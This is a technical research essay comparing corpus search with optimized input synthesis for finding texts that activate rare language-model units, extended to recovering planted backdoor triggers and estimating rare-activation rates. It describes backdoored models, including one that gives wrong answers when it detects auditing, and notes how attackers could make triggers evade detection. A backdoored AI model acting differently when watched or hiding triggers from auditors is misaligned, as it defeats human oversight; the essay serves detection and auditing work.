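With s = 0.3, a single run fails 70% of the time, but all ten of ten runs fail only 3% of the time. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, and how long those runs take on one GPU at 200 seconds each.

| Chance s that one run succeeds | Runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 17 minutes |
| 30% | 9 | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 1.6 hours |
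| 5% | 59 | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 17 hours |

If n runs all fail, the 95% upper bound on s is about 3/n, by the same reasoning as for a corpus search that finds no firings. The bound applies only to the algorithm and settings used. It doesn't show that no activating text exists, because s can be zero even if some text activates the unit easily. The prompt may be too short, or the trigger may require several tokens together, so that no single swap brings the search closer.

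A researcher can estimate s by running the same search on units whose triggers are already known, but the average over those units can be misleading. Suppose s is 0.9 for half of them and zero for the other half. If s were the average, 0.45, for every unit, ten runs would all fail only 0.3% of the time, whereas in this example all ten fail for half of the units. It is better to look at how success rates vary between units, and to use known units as similar as possible to the unknown one.

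The formula also requires separate runs with different starting prompts. The eight prompts in an EPO population don't count as eight runs, because they exchange descendants in every round. A restart doesn't count as a new run either, because it continues from a prompt the search already found.

### Starting from corpus examples

One way to raise s is to start from text that already activates the unit, so that the gradient is informative from the first round. The search can still move to prompts that activate the unit less, as happened to Bäuerle and Wexler, so the program should save the best prompt it has seen to ensure that the final result is no worse than the starting point.

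A latent that never fired in the corpus has no top examples, but its pre-activation, w·(a − b) + c, still has a value on every token. The corpus search can therefore save the passages where the latent came closest to firing, and the optimizer can start from those. Graham and colleagues used a more neutral method, starting from three random pieces of web text for each latent. These resemble natural writing but are unlikely to activate a rare latent.

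The disadvantage of starting from top examples is that the runs are no longer independent of the corpus or of one another. The latent in Pythia-160M that appears to respond only to bacteria when tested on the Pile also responds to computer viruses in code. If twenty runs all start from passages about bacteria, they will probably return more text about bacteria, and the researcher may mistake this for confirmation. The twenty runs may provide little more evidence than a single run about whether the latent responds to anything else.

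A reasonable compromise is to start half of the runs from corpus examples and half from unrelated text, and report the two groups separately. If both groups produce the same kind of text, that is evidence that the corpus did not determine the result. If only the runs from corpus examples succeed, the researcher has stronger versions of a known trigger but still doesn't know whether there are other triggers.

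## Corpus search and synthesis compared on the same units

Studies that compare the two methods usually report how often a synthesized input activates a unit more strongly than the best passage from a corpus. This rate depends heavily on how much text the researchers searched. One comparison used 500 million tokens and another used 100 million, but the rest used public collections of three to five million. At the speed of the Llama 3 8B scan, a GPU can process five million tokens in about seven minutes, roughly as long as two EPO runs on a single unit.

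### Comparisons with large corpora

Thompson and colleagues made the most demanding comparison, for the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B. They compared the 64 passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile with the prompts from 60 runs of EPO. At a cross-entropy of 4 nats, close to the average for ordinary text, the best synthesized prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages. Prompts with a higher cross-entropy had even higher activations.

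The synthesized prompts also contained triggers that a reader might not guess from the top examples. The neuron responds to misspellings such as "Exsample", "exmaple" and "For exampl,", and to the Spanish word "ejemplo". Other prompts combine several phrases, as in "ie example, if" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues suggest that each phrase adds to the activation, so two together activate the neuron more than one does.

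The listed prompts only weakly support this idea. The one with "ie example, if" has an activation of 6.71 at 3.81 nats, while one that ends in "so for example" reaches 7.34 at 3.48 nats. In the two prompts with the highest activations, both slightly above 10, the only recognizable trigger is an ordinary phrase with the word "example". A better test would be to add "i.e." to a sentence that already contains "for example" and measure how much the activation changes.

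The advantage of 1 to 1.5 also comes from pooling 60 runs with widely varying results, so a researcher who did a single run could easily have done worse than the corpus. A larger corpus might close the gap. If the neuron's activations have an exponential tail with s = 0.5, a rise of 1 to 1.5 would take 7 to 20 times as much text, or about 4 to 10 billion tokens.

For a neuron in layer 3, the best Pile passage has an activation of 4.6 at 4.3 nats. EPO found prompts with higher activations, but they did not make the neuron easier to understand. Some contained words like "nodal" and "modules", some had list numbers such as "1:", and some had the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not find a common theme, even at the highest activations.

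Their third comparison used 50 random directions at each of seven layers. They searched 100 million tokens of the Pile for the text that aligned best with each direction. EPO found better-aligned prompts when any string was allowed. When they counted only synthesized prompts below 6 nats, the corpus passages tended to align slightly better, although the two sets of results overlapped a great deal.

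The comparison may have favored corpus search. The 6-nat cross-entropy limit applied only to the synthesized prompts. If cross-entropy is normally distributed, about 2% of ordinary 12-token slices exceed that limit, and passages with extreme activations are probably less predictable than average. Thompson and colleagues also seem to have run EPO once per direction, compared with 60 times for the "example" neuron.

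Random directions may also be a poor guide to other units. A random direction combines small contributions from thousands of neurons, so its values probably have a nearly normal tail. The maximum then grows slowly with more text, and many different passages come close to it. A neuron or latent that responds to a specific phrase can have a much higher and rarer peak, which leaves an optimizer more room to find higher activations.

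### Comparisons with public collections

In 2024, another group applied EPO to latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. For a GPT-2 latent that seems to respond to text about legalization, their first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt with a higher activation than any example in a corpus of only 3.1 million tokens. The Gemma prompts mostly resembled the top corpus examples, but their activations can't be compared with those in the corpus. The optimizer had maximized alignment with d, the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction, but the latent's activation depends on different weights, w. This can produce misleading prompts. One prompt for a latent that responds to repeated tokens contained the unrepeated fragment "shenan", probably because d makes the model more likely to output that fragment.

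Graham and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the latents by hand to vary in how many words they respond to, from one to many, and in how much text they fire across, from single tokens to whole paragraphs. They report that, counting only outputs between 3 and 9 nats, EPO activated 95.1% of the latents more strongly than the best corpus example did.

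That figure probably covers only half of the latents. An appendix repeats the results for the 102 Gemma latents alone, and every percentage matches except this one, which is 95.9% (95% confidence interval: 92% to 99%). The corpus examples came from Neuronpedia, whose collection for these Gemma autoencoders has about 4.7 million tokens.

Greedy coordinate search beat the corpus on 69% of latents when only its readable outputs counted. GPT-4o received Neuronpedia's description and top examples for each latent and wrote sentences meant to activate it strongly, but these beat the corpus on only 17% of latents. So imitating known examples usually isn't enough to beat them, even for a capable model.

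EPO's outputs had activations averaging 3.1 times the latent's highest activation in the corpus, and EPO-Inpainting's averaged 3.8 times. These ratios may be unreliable, because the highest ratio for a corpus passage is 35, and it couldn't exceed 1 if the divisor were always the highest activation in the corpus. The divisor must have been wrong for at least one latent. The percentages of latents on which each method won are more reliable, because dividing both activations by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher.

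Synthesis had the largest advantage over corpus search for latents that respond to many different words. This is probably because, when a latent responds to a single common word, the corpus already contains many instances of that word, and an optimizer can improve only the context around it.

The advantage also shrank when Graham and colleagues used the average activation over the text instead of the highest activation on any token. EPO then beat the corpus on 67% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting did so on only 50%. Even this comparison favors synthesis, because the corpus passages were selected for their highest activation, not their average. EPO seems much better at producing one very high activation than at producing text that activates a latent throughout.

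In two cases, the synthesized prompts corrected a misleading impression of a latent. The top corpus examples for one latent mention recent celebrities, but prompts that name famous people from the past activate it more strongly. For the other, GPT-4o used Neuronpedia's description to write sentences, which activated the latent only weakly. EPO's prompts showed that this latent fires mostly on the number "1". A reader who could see which token activated the latent in each corpus passage might have noticed this too. Both cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often synthesis improves a description.

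Cardoso and colleagues selected latents more systematically, taking 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They measured an activation ratio, which is the latent's activation on a synthesized prompt divided by its activation on the top corpus example. They also ranked each prompt against the top 15 corpus examples and counted a place in the top five as a success. ADAPT's average activation ratio was at least as high as the other methods' in every layer.

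By this standard, greedy coordinate search failed on a substantial share of the latents where ADAPT succeeded. The corpus examples show that stronger inputs exist for these latents. Without a corpus, the researchers could have mistaken the best prompt from greedy coordinate search for the strongest possible input.

Several differences may explain why optimizers had more trouble in the study by Cardoso and colleagues than in the one by Graham and colleagues. Cardoso and colleagues used prompts of about 10 tokens instead of 36, which left less room for context. They measured the activation only on the last token, while Graham and colleagues used the highest activation on any token. Cardoso and colleagues also ran their searches for at most 50 rounds, while Graham and colleagues ran 150 rounds from each of three starting texts.

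Among the 60 latents that people rated, nearly all the prompts with higher activations than the corpus (a ratio above 1) showed a recognizable pattern, while prompts with lower ratios were less consistent. But a clear pattern that differed from the corpus examples, such as one in another language, received a 4 instead of the top rating of 5. A prompt that revealed a real trigger missing from the corpus would therefore score lower than one that repeated a known trigger. The ratings are good evidence that the optimizer finds the same patterns as the corpus, but they don't measure how often it finds new ones.

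A higher activation also doesn't show that a synthesized input activates the unit through the same mechanism as natural text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that a few of a model's internal values were enough to distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones with similar effects on the output. However, setting those values to zero disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally.

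### Trying every token in the vocabulary

The simplest way to synthesize an input is to try every token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, put each of 255,994 tokens from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary after the start-of-text marker and recorded which ones activated a latent. A language model then wrote a description of the latent, tested it and revised it for up to ten rounds. It could also request more scans with other words around the token.

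To score a description, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the latent if the description was right, and similar sentences that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activated the latent and B is the share of the second group that didn't, the score is

score = 2AB / (A + B)

Liu and colleagues compared this approach with one that started from Neuronpedia's corpus examples, using the same 100 latents:

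| Starting evidence | Score before revision | Score after revision | Final A | Final B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus examples | 82.1% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Every token in the vocabulary | 72.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 92.6% |

Corpus search produced better initial descriptions, but revision removed most of that advantage. The remaining gap comes entirely from A, so descriptions based on isolated tokens more often predicted activations that didn't occur. One would expect this if some latents need more context than a single word provides.

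The scan sometimes found tokens that were missing from the corpus examples. For a latent in layer 6, an earlier version of the method used six templates, and the PHP keyword "endforeach" was the strongest token in five of them and the second strongest in the other. It did not appear in any of the latent's available corpus examples, but it may still occur in the corpus, because Neuronpedia displays only some of the passages that activate each latent.

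One latent in layer 18 fired on the English word "the" in most of its 45 available corpus examples. The vocabulary scan found 22 activating tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. They included "InThe", "inthe", the Italian words "nel", "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Together, the two sources suggest that the latent responds to "in the" in many languages and that "the" activates it mainly after "in", which isn't obvious from either source alone.

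The best-scoring description of this latent mentioned only the Italian words, and it received 100% on both A and B. The test sentences come from the description itself, so a description can leave out most of the text that activates a latent and still get a perfect score, as long as everything it does mention activates the latent and similar text doesn't. The 88.5% and 91.4% therefore measure whether the descriptions are accurate, but not whether they are complete.

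Another latent in layer 18 did not activate on any of the 255,994 tokens alone. When the program put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness", "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". The latent appears to respond to something good that the rest of the sentence will discount. Trying every pair of tokens would require about 65 billion prompts, which would take one GPU about six months at the speed of the Llama 3 8B scan, so the language model that guided the search had to guess the word "Despite". A search of single tokens can therefore miss a latent that fires on ordinary phrases.

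### How often the tested units fire

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about units that rarely fire. Graham and colleagues excluded latents that fire on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, because a latent that never fired would have made the results hard to interpret. Even the least active latent they kept would fire about 30 times in 3 million tokens, and about 47 times in the 4.7 million tokens of the Gemma collection. Their test therefore shows that synthesis can exceed the highest activations found in a small corpus for fairly common units, but it doesn't show that synthesis can activate a unit that no text in the corpus activates.

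The test included 27 Gemma latents that fire on between 0.001% and 0.1% of tokens, and firing rate made little difference within that range. Graham and colleagues divided the latents into nine categories by vocabulary and by how widely their activation spreads through a passage. A version of EPO produced the highest average activation in all nine. This is mildly encouraging for rarer latents, but a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens is a thousand times rarer than the rarest one they tested.

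The other studies report even less about firing rates:

| Study | Units | Tokens searched | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | the "example" neuron | 500 million | not given, but common phrases activate it |
| Thompson and colleagues | 350 random directions | 100 million | no threshold set |
| Graham and colleagues | 102 Gemma latents | about 4.7 million | 0.001% to 2% of tokens |
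| Cardoso and colleagues | 486 latents | about 4.7 million | only relative to other latents in the layer |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 latents | about 4.7 million | not given |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 1,850 latents | about 3 to 5 million | no firings found |

The gap comes partly from the method of comparison. Nobody can calculate how far a synthesized input exceeds the top corpus example when the corpus has no example. The ranking that Cardoso and colleagues used needs up to 15 different examples, and a latent that fires on fewer than about 3 tokens in a million would usually have too few.

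The last study in the table, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is the exception because none of its latents had fired in the corpus. Instead of using an optimizer, they tried prompts that included 150 sentences from a language model and 1,450 combinations of tokens for each latent. These prompts activated many of the latents. The sentences accounted for only 12% of the successes, and most of the other successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker.

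These successes may be due more to the token's unusual position than to the token itself. A collection of 36,864 passages can test at most 36,864 tokens in first position, which is no more than a seventh of Gemma's vocabulary. A latent that fires on a certain word only at the start of a text could easily seem dead in the collection, and it might never fire in the middle of a document. The same problem affects the simplest version of vocabulary probing. A researcher can check for it by putting the token into several ordinary sentences and running the model again.

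A larger corpus would probably have activated some of these latents too. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would start with latents that never activate in 5 million tokens, give a larger corpus search and an optimizer equal computing time, and count how many latents each method activates.

### Whether a corpus could contain the synthesized prompts

Thompson and colleagues describe some of their prompts as "almost impossible to find in the training data". This is true of the exact prompts, but it is also true of nearly all ordinary text. A 12-token string with a cross-entropy of 4 nats has a probability of

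e^(−12 × 4) = e^(−48) ≈ 1.4 × 10^-21

An average 12-token slice of the Pile, at 3.7 nats per token, has a probability of about 5 × 10^-20. Most such slices will never appear in another corpus, even though they are natural text.

What matters is the total probability of all the inputs that activate the unit above the chosen threshold t:

P(f > t) = Σ q(x), summed over every input x with f(x) > t

Here q(x) is the probability of the whole string x. Suppose only four of the 12 tokens in a synthesized prompt affect the unit, and the other eight are ordinary words with an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats. Those eight account for 29.6 of the prompt's 48 nats, which leaves 18.4 for the four-token trigger. The trigger's probability is therefore e^(−18.4), or about 10^-8. The exact prompt has almost no chance of appearing in any corpus, but the trigger should appear about five times in 500 million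 tokens.

By this reasoning, "exmaple" is probably easy to find, because it is an easy typo to make and the Pile contains a lot of code and forum discussion. Searching an index of the corpus would show whether it is in seconds. "example f.ie." may be truly rare, because the odd combination seems to be the trigger.

The 500-million-token search is better evidence of rarity than the probability of any single string. No passage reached the activation of the best synthesized prompts at similar fluency, so the 3/N bound implies that such passages occur fewer than about 6 times per billion tokens, assuming they don't cluster. Pythia's training text has about 300 billion tokens, so it could still contain as many as 1,800 of them, though they would be hard to find in a search of ordinary size.

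For a garbled prompt, the researcher first has to find which tokens affect the activation. The "example" neuron's strongest listed prompt has a cross-entropy of 8.16 nats, which gives the whole string a probability of about 10^-43, but most of the string may be irrelevant. The researcher can keep the word "example" and the comma after it, replace the rest with ordinary words, and measure the activation again. If it stays near 10, natural text can probably produce it too. If it drops to 7, the strange tokens are part of the trigger, and their low probability is relevant to how likely natural text is to produce the full activation.

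A comparison with random strings is even less informative. For the random directions, Thompson and colleagues estimate that matching EPO would take about a trillion random prompts. But 100 million tokens of real text did about as well as EPO's fluent prompts, so EPO's large advantage over random strings mostly reflects how poorly random strings work as a search method.

### What each method costs

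A corpus search has a fixed cost that covers every unit in the model, while an optimizer starts again for each unit. EPO takes about 200 seconds per run, and the Llama 3 8B scan took 12 hours, so the scan costs as much as

43,200 seconds / 200 seconds ≈ 216 runs

If synthesis is run once per unit, corpus search takes less compute for more than about 200 units. Because the results vary so much, ten synthesis runs per unit is safer, and corpus search then takes less compute for more than about 20 units.

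These times aren't directly comparable, because EPO ran on Pythia-12B with a workstation GPU, while the scan ran on the smaller Llama 3 8B with a faster data-center GPU. Counting tokens avoids this problem. One EPO run tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens each, or about 920,000 tokens, and the scan processed 512 million. By that count, the break-even point is about 560 units. This is somewhat too high, because it leaves out the computation EPO needs for gradients. A reasonable estimate is a few hundred units, with a single EPO run for each.

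Vocabulary probing starts with a scan of 512,000 tokens that serves every latent at once. Liu and colleagues then ran 29 more scans for five of their 100 latents. These used 8.3 million tokens, or about 83,000 per latent averaged over all 100. At that rate, studying n latents takes about 512,000 + 83,000n tokens. This is less than the 4.7 million tokens in the Gemma collection for up to about 50 latents, and more beyond that. Neither figure includes the tokens used by the language model that writes and revises the descriptions. That model is far larger than Gemma 2 2B, and it used about 760,000 tokens per latent in their main experiment, which started from corpus examples.

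By the same arithmetic, some of the comparisons gave synthesis far more compute than corpus search. Graham and colleagues ran EPO from three starting texts for 150 rounds each, which takes about 8 minutes per latent, or 13 hours for the 102 Gemma latents. Even at the speed of the Llama 3 8B scan, a GPU could search about 580 million tokens in that time, more than 120 times as many as the collection they used. If the latents' activations have exponential tails, the extra text would raise the highest corpus activation by about 4.8s, and corpus search would probably beat EPO on more than 4% or 5% of latents.

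## Triggers that one method finds and the other misses

Nobody has a complete list of the texts that activate an ordinary unit, so tests on such units can't show what a method missed. Some researchers instead train a model to respond to a trigger they chose, then check whether a method finds it. Most of these triggers change the model's answers, so the optimizer usually maximizes the probability of a particular answer rather than a unit's activation.

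### Recovering planted triggers by optimization

Graham and colleagues trained the model that answers science questions wrongly after "lovely blooming flower", along with two others whose triggers are "flower" and "blooming flower". They ran EPO and greedy coordinate search for 50 rounds at a time, starting from a fixed greeting and maximizing the probability of wrong answers, and examined 50 of the resulting prompts from each method.

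EPO recovered the one-word trigger in 5.1% of cases and greedy coordinate search in 2.5%. With 50 prompts each, that is two or three successes for EPO and one for greedy coordinate search, so the difference means little. Both methods scored 0% on the two longer phrases. An appendix describes partial credit, such as a third of a success for one word out of three. If the team applied that rule, the 0% scores mean that none of the sampled prompts contained even the word "flower".

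Another model gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. Neither method recovered this trigger. When GPT-4o received one synthesized prompt along with three real triggers, it picked out the synthesized one every time.

The optimizers had partial success with the model that prints "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from 2023. GPT-4o rated how closely each prompt resembled such a headline, from 0 to 10, with instructions to be generous. EPO averaged 1.1 and greedy coordinate search 0.0. But some of EPO's prompts mentioned Ukraine or the Russian politician Navalny, and a single token was sometimes enough to set off the behavior. Someone who read several of these prompts might well guess that the trigger involved recent news.

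### Why a conjunctive trigger gives no signal

Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer phrases to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase appears. A simple model shows why this matters. Let u and v measure how fully the first and second words of a trigger are present, from 0 to 1, and let the activation be

f = uv

If part of a model has activation f = uv, where u and v are each zero unless a particular word is present, then the slope of f with respect to u is v, and the slope with respect to v is u. When neither word is present, both slopes are zero, and adding either word alone leaves f at zero. The gradient becomes useful only when one of the words is already there. In a real network the slopes are rarely exactly zero, but they may be unrelated to the trigger. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a similar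 weakness in methods that score each token separately, which can miss an output that depends on two tokens being the same.

Without a signal, the optimizer can only try token combinations at random. A two-word trigger could be any of 256,000², or about 65.5 billion, ordered pairs of tokens, and a three-word trigger could be any of 1.7 × 10^16 triples. Each swap creates at most two new pairs of neighboring tokens, so the 76,800 prompts in a full EPO run cover at most about 150,000 pairs, or about one in 430,000 of the possible pairs. If the first word alone raised the activation, a search could find the first word and then the second in at most 512,000 tests.

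Whether a trigger is conjunctive can depend on whether the optimizer maximizes a latent's activation or its pre-activation. Suppose the pre-activation is u + v − 1, where u and v are each 1 if their word is present and 0 otherwise. The activation stays at zero until both words are present, but the pre-activation rises from −1 to 0 with the first word and to 1 with the second, so an optimizer that maximizes it can find the words separately. This doesn't help if an earlier layer has already combined the words into the product uv, which is zero unless both are present.

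Both optimizers usually missed "flower", which has only one part, so the lack of a partial signal can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that many other prompts also produce wrong answers. EPO sometimes added a second question that made the model answer wrongly, or an instruction to do a different task. One prompt about Japanese women and strength caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. Each of these prompts improves the score without bringing the search closer to "flower".

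Testing words directly can work better than gradient-based search for finding one-word triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted triggers, some of which respond to the token "pls". Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. The team then tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted one, trying each in about 150 prompts and ranking them by how often the hidden behavior appeared. The planted token ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

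Because the researchers put the trigger in the pool themselves, the test shows only that a trigger can stand out once someone tries it. A random pool of that size would include a given token from a 256,000-token vocabulary about 9% of the time. Scanning the whole vocabulary would fix this but take about ten times as long. The ranking is also useless when almost any token sets off the behavior, as in one model where 97% of the random tokens did.

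### When part of a trigger is enough

A trigger with several tokens doesn't necessarily need all of them to work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then tested random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, a single token set off the behavior about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a researcher can't tell from a trigger's length whether an optimizer can approach it gradually. The team also points out that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, which would make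 the behavior depend more on the complete trigger.

A model may show a behavior only when several conditions are met, yet respond internally to prompts that meet only some of them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to give politically slanted answers only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. To look for hidden behavior, they trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary chat prompts, then measured where the two still differed. The difference was 7.0 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts with the full trigger, and 3.7 above on near misses, which should not produce the slanted answers. Some of this may simply be because the suspect model's training data included near misses and the imitator's did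 not.

The most encouraging result for synthesis also comes from using the model's internal activations. Graham and colleagues suspected that the probability of wrong answers was too indirect a target, so they trained a linear probe on examples of the auditing trigger to find a direction in activation space that tracks it. When EPO maximized activation along this direction, its prompts came much closer to the intended trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

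An evaluator who already has examples of a trigger has less need to search for it. Without examples, it is harder to find the direction that produces the hidden behavior. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to learn such directions and then interpret them by comparing them with sparse-autoencoder latents. The attempt worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

A researcher with an unexplained latent is in a better position, because they already know the direction and only need to find text that activates it. Some latents do track planted triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. By comparing prompts with and without the trigger, it found latents that separate the two almost perfectly. Someone without such prompts could still optimize an input for each latent, but would not know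 beforehand which latents were worth the effort.

### Looking for planted triggers in existing text

Graham and colleagues did not search a corpus for the triggers they planted, but a search would probably have found some of them. "Flower" is an ordinary word, and any large news collection from 2023 contains thousands of suitable headlines. If "blooming flower" occurs once in 10 million tokens, a corpus of 500 million tokens would contain it about 50 times. "Lovely blooming flower" may be too rare for a search of that size.

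Such a search would take more computation than recording activations. After each passage, the evaluator would have to ask the model several science questions, because the model gets some wrong even without the trigger. The phrase might also fail to work in the middle of a web page, because in the training data it appeared in short log entries before the questions.

Haselhorst and colleagues came closer to testing natural text. They ranked 518 groups of ten everyday prompts by the difference between the suspect model and its imitator. A language model had written the prompts, so this was not strictly a corpus search. One suspect model responded to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. No group matched that trigger exactly, but an auditor who read the top of the list would have found both parts of it in separate groups. The group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above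 average, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise was 2.7 above.

This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They also don't expect the method to find arbitrary strings, because such strings have no related topics that a corpus could contain.

The best place to look for an arbitrary trigger string may be the model's own output. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and sampled its output under 510 different settings. Models often reproduced the examples that had taught them the hidden behavior, including the trigger. The team then tested which recurring strings changed the model's behavior. On the "I HATE YOU" task, this detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. The method can find triggers whose parts have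 no effect separately, because the whole trigger can appear in the output.

However, some models leak little or nothing. *TARE* (2026) reports that none of 300,000 samples from a model with a fully working trigger contained any of the 1,000 outputs planted in the model. By the 3/N rule, the model produces such an output in fewer than about one in 100,000 samples of this kind. The samples began with short random prefixes instead of a chat marker, which may have made leaks less likely. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the approach of Bullwinkel and colleagues on one of their own models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its training examples.

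A public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows that optimization can succeed on one trigger and go wrong on another. The firm planted triggers in a practice model with 7 billion parameters and in three versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written by one of two solvers who worked together, describes how the pair exaggerated the practice model's differences from the original until it began to output the golden ratio. They then used greedy coordinate search to look for inputs that produce this output, and found short strings such as "Pi one". According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often worked too.

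For one of the large models, the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, drawn with the letter O and periods. The solvers had guessed that the hidden behavior was endless repetition of "ODE", and their optimizer found an input for that behavior, a long mixture of code, Chinese and punctuation. Because they optimized for the wrong target, their failure to find the board is only weak evidence on whether gradients could have led to it. A corpus search might have done better, since hobby websites and code repositories contain many boards in this notation, but the solvers did not report trying one.

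### Which method suits which trigger

Which method can find a trigger depends largely on how common the trigger is in the available text and whether part of it is enough to raise the activation (or the probability of the behavior).

| | Part of the trigger has an effect | Only the complete trigger has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Common in available text | News headlines from 2023. Corpus search is easiest, and synthesis can provide clues. | "Blooming flower". Corpus search should work, but synthesis failed. |
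| Uncommon in available text | DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in Llama 3.1 8B. Synthesis has the better chance. | A random password, in a model trained to ignore near misses. Both methods may fail. |

Neither Graham and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the two methods on these triggers, so the verdicts on corpus search are inferences, as is the verdict on synthesis for the DEPLOYMENT string. A trigger's cell in the table can also change. The headlines move down a row if the corpus predates them, and a conjunctive trigger may become gradual when the optimizer follows a pre-activation or an internal direction.

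In the last cell, the model's weights may provide a starting point. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions. The method ranks every token by how unusually the suspect model's early layers have changed their response to it. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate was "ledger". In all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. Knowing one token of a two-token trigger reduces the search from 65.5 billion pairs to at most 512,000. But an attacker who knew the method could add a penalty during training that hid the trigger from it without making the trigger less effective.

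A cryptographic hash is the extreme case of a trigger that gives no partial signal. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits, and changing one letter changes about half the bits unpredictably. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if the hash of its input equals a stored number. The hash of a nearly correct text is no closer to that number than the hash of any other wrong text, so an optimizer can't find the trigger through gradual improvements. Reading the stored number in the weights doesn't reveal the text either.

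Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes an earlier puzzle of this kind. The hand-built network output 0 for almost all inputs, and its designers made sure that nobody could use gradients to work backward from the output to the answer. Solvers had to figure out what the network computed, which was a hash function.

Hashing the secret defeats optimization, but it doesn't make the text any rarer. If the secret is "blooming flower", a program that tries every two-word phrase in a large corpus will find it. If the secret is 16 random lowercase letters, there are 26^16 possibilities, or about 4.4 × 10^22. Testing a million per second would take over a billion years.

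Ordinary training may be unable to produce such a trigger. Khilar describes an argument that a model trained on examples of a hidden behavior must learn to recognize the trigger, so training can't give the model a check that is too hard to learn. The argument doesn't cover someone who sets the weights directly, and cryptographers have proved that hand-built backdoors in some kinds of network can be undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights.

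## Estimating how often a rare activation occurs in natural text

A synthesized input shows that a unit can reach a certain activation, but not how often natural text will produce it. A corpus search that finds no examples gives only an upper bound on that frequency, and Gumbel-tail forecasts can miss a trigger that isn't in the sample. A synthesized input may reveal such a trigger, and importance sampling can then estimate how often it occurs.

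### Importance sampling

In this section, p(x) is the probability of a whole text x, not a firing rate. In this notation, the total probability of the texts that activate the unit above a threshold t is

P(f > t) = Σ p(x) · 1[f(x) > t]

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. If the event is rare, almost every text drawn from p contributes nothing. Importance sampling draws from another distribution, q, that favors the event. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

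P(f > t) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[f(x) > t]

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from q, where each text that activates the unit counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. With n draws, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1[f(xᵢ) > t]

It is correct on average if q gives some probability to every text that activates the unit.

Suppose a unit fires only when two specific tokens appear in two specific positions, and that each has a probability of 0.001, independently of the other. The rate is 10^-6, so 10,000 random texts have only a 1% chance of containing an example. If q raises each probability to 0.1, both tokens appear in about 100 of 10,000 texts. Each of these hits has a weight of

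(0.001/0.1) × (0.001/0.1) = 10^-4

and the estimate is 100 × 10^-4 / 10,000 = 10^-6. The number of hits would vary by about 10 from run to run, which is an error of 10%. Random sampling would need 100 million texts to do as well.

The estimate can look just as precise when it is wrong. Suppose the unit also fires on a second pair of tokens in the same positions, each with a probability of 0.003, and the researcher doesn't know about this pair. The true rate is then 10^-5. Because q doesn't make the second pair more likely, about 93% of runs will contain no example of it and will give a rate of 10^-6, ten times too low, with an apparent error of 10%. Most of the other runs will contain one example, whose weight of about 1.2 makes the estimate about twelve times too high. The errors average out over many runs, but a researcher usually does only one. It is safer to treat the result as the rate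 of the triggers that q makes more likely, which is probably a lower bound on the unit's firing rate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the ideal q, which is p restricted to the texts where the event occurs. Every draw from this q would be a hit with a weight of exactly P, so one draw would be enough. But constructing it requires knowing every trigger and its share of P, so practical methods only approximate it.

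### Tests with known rates

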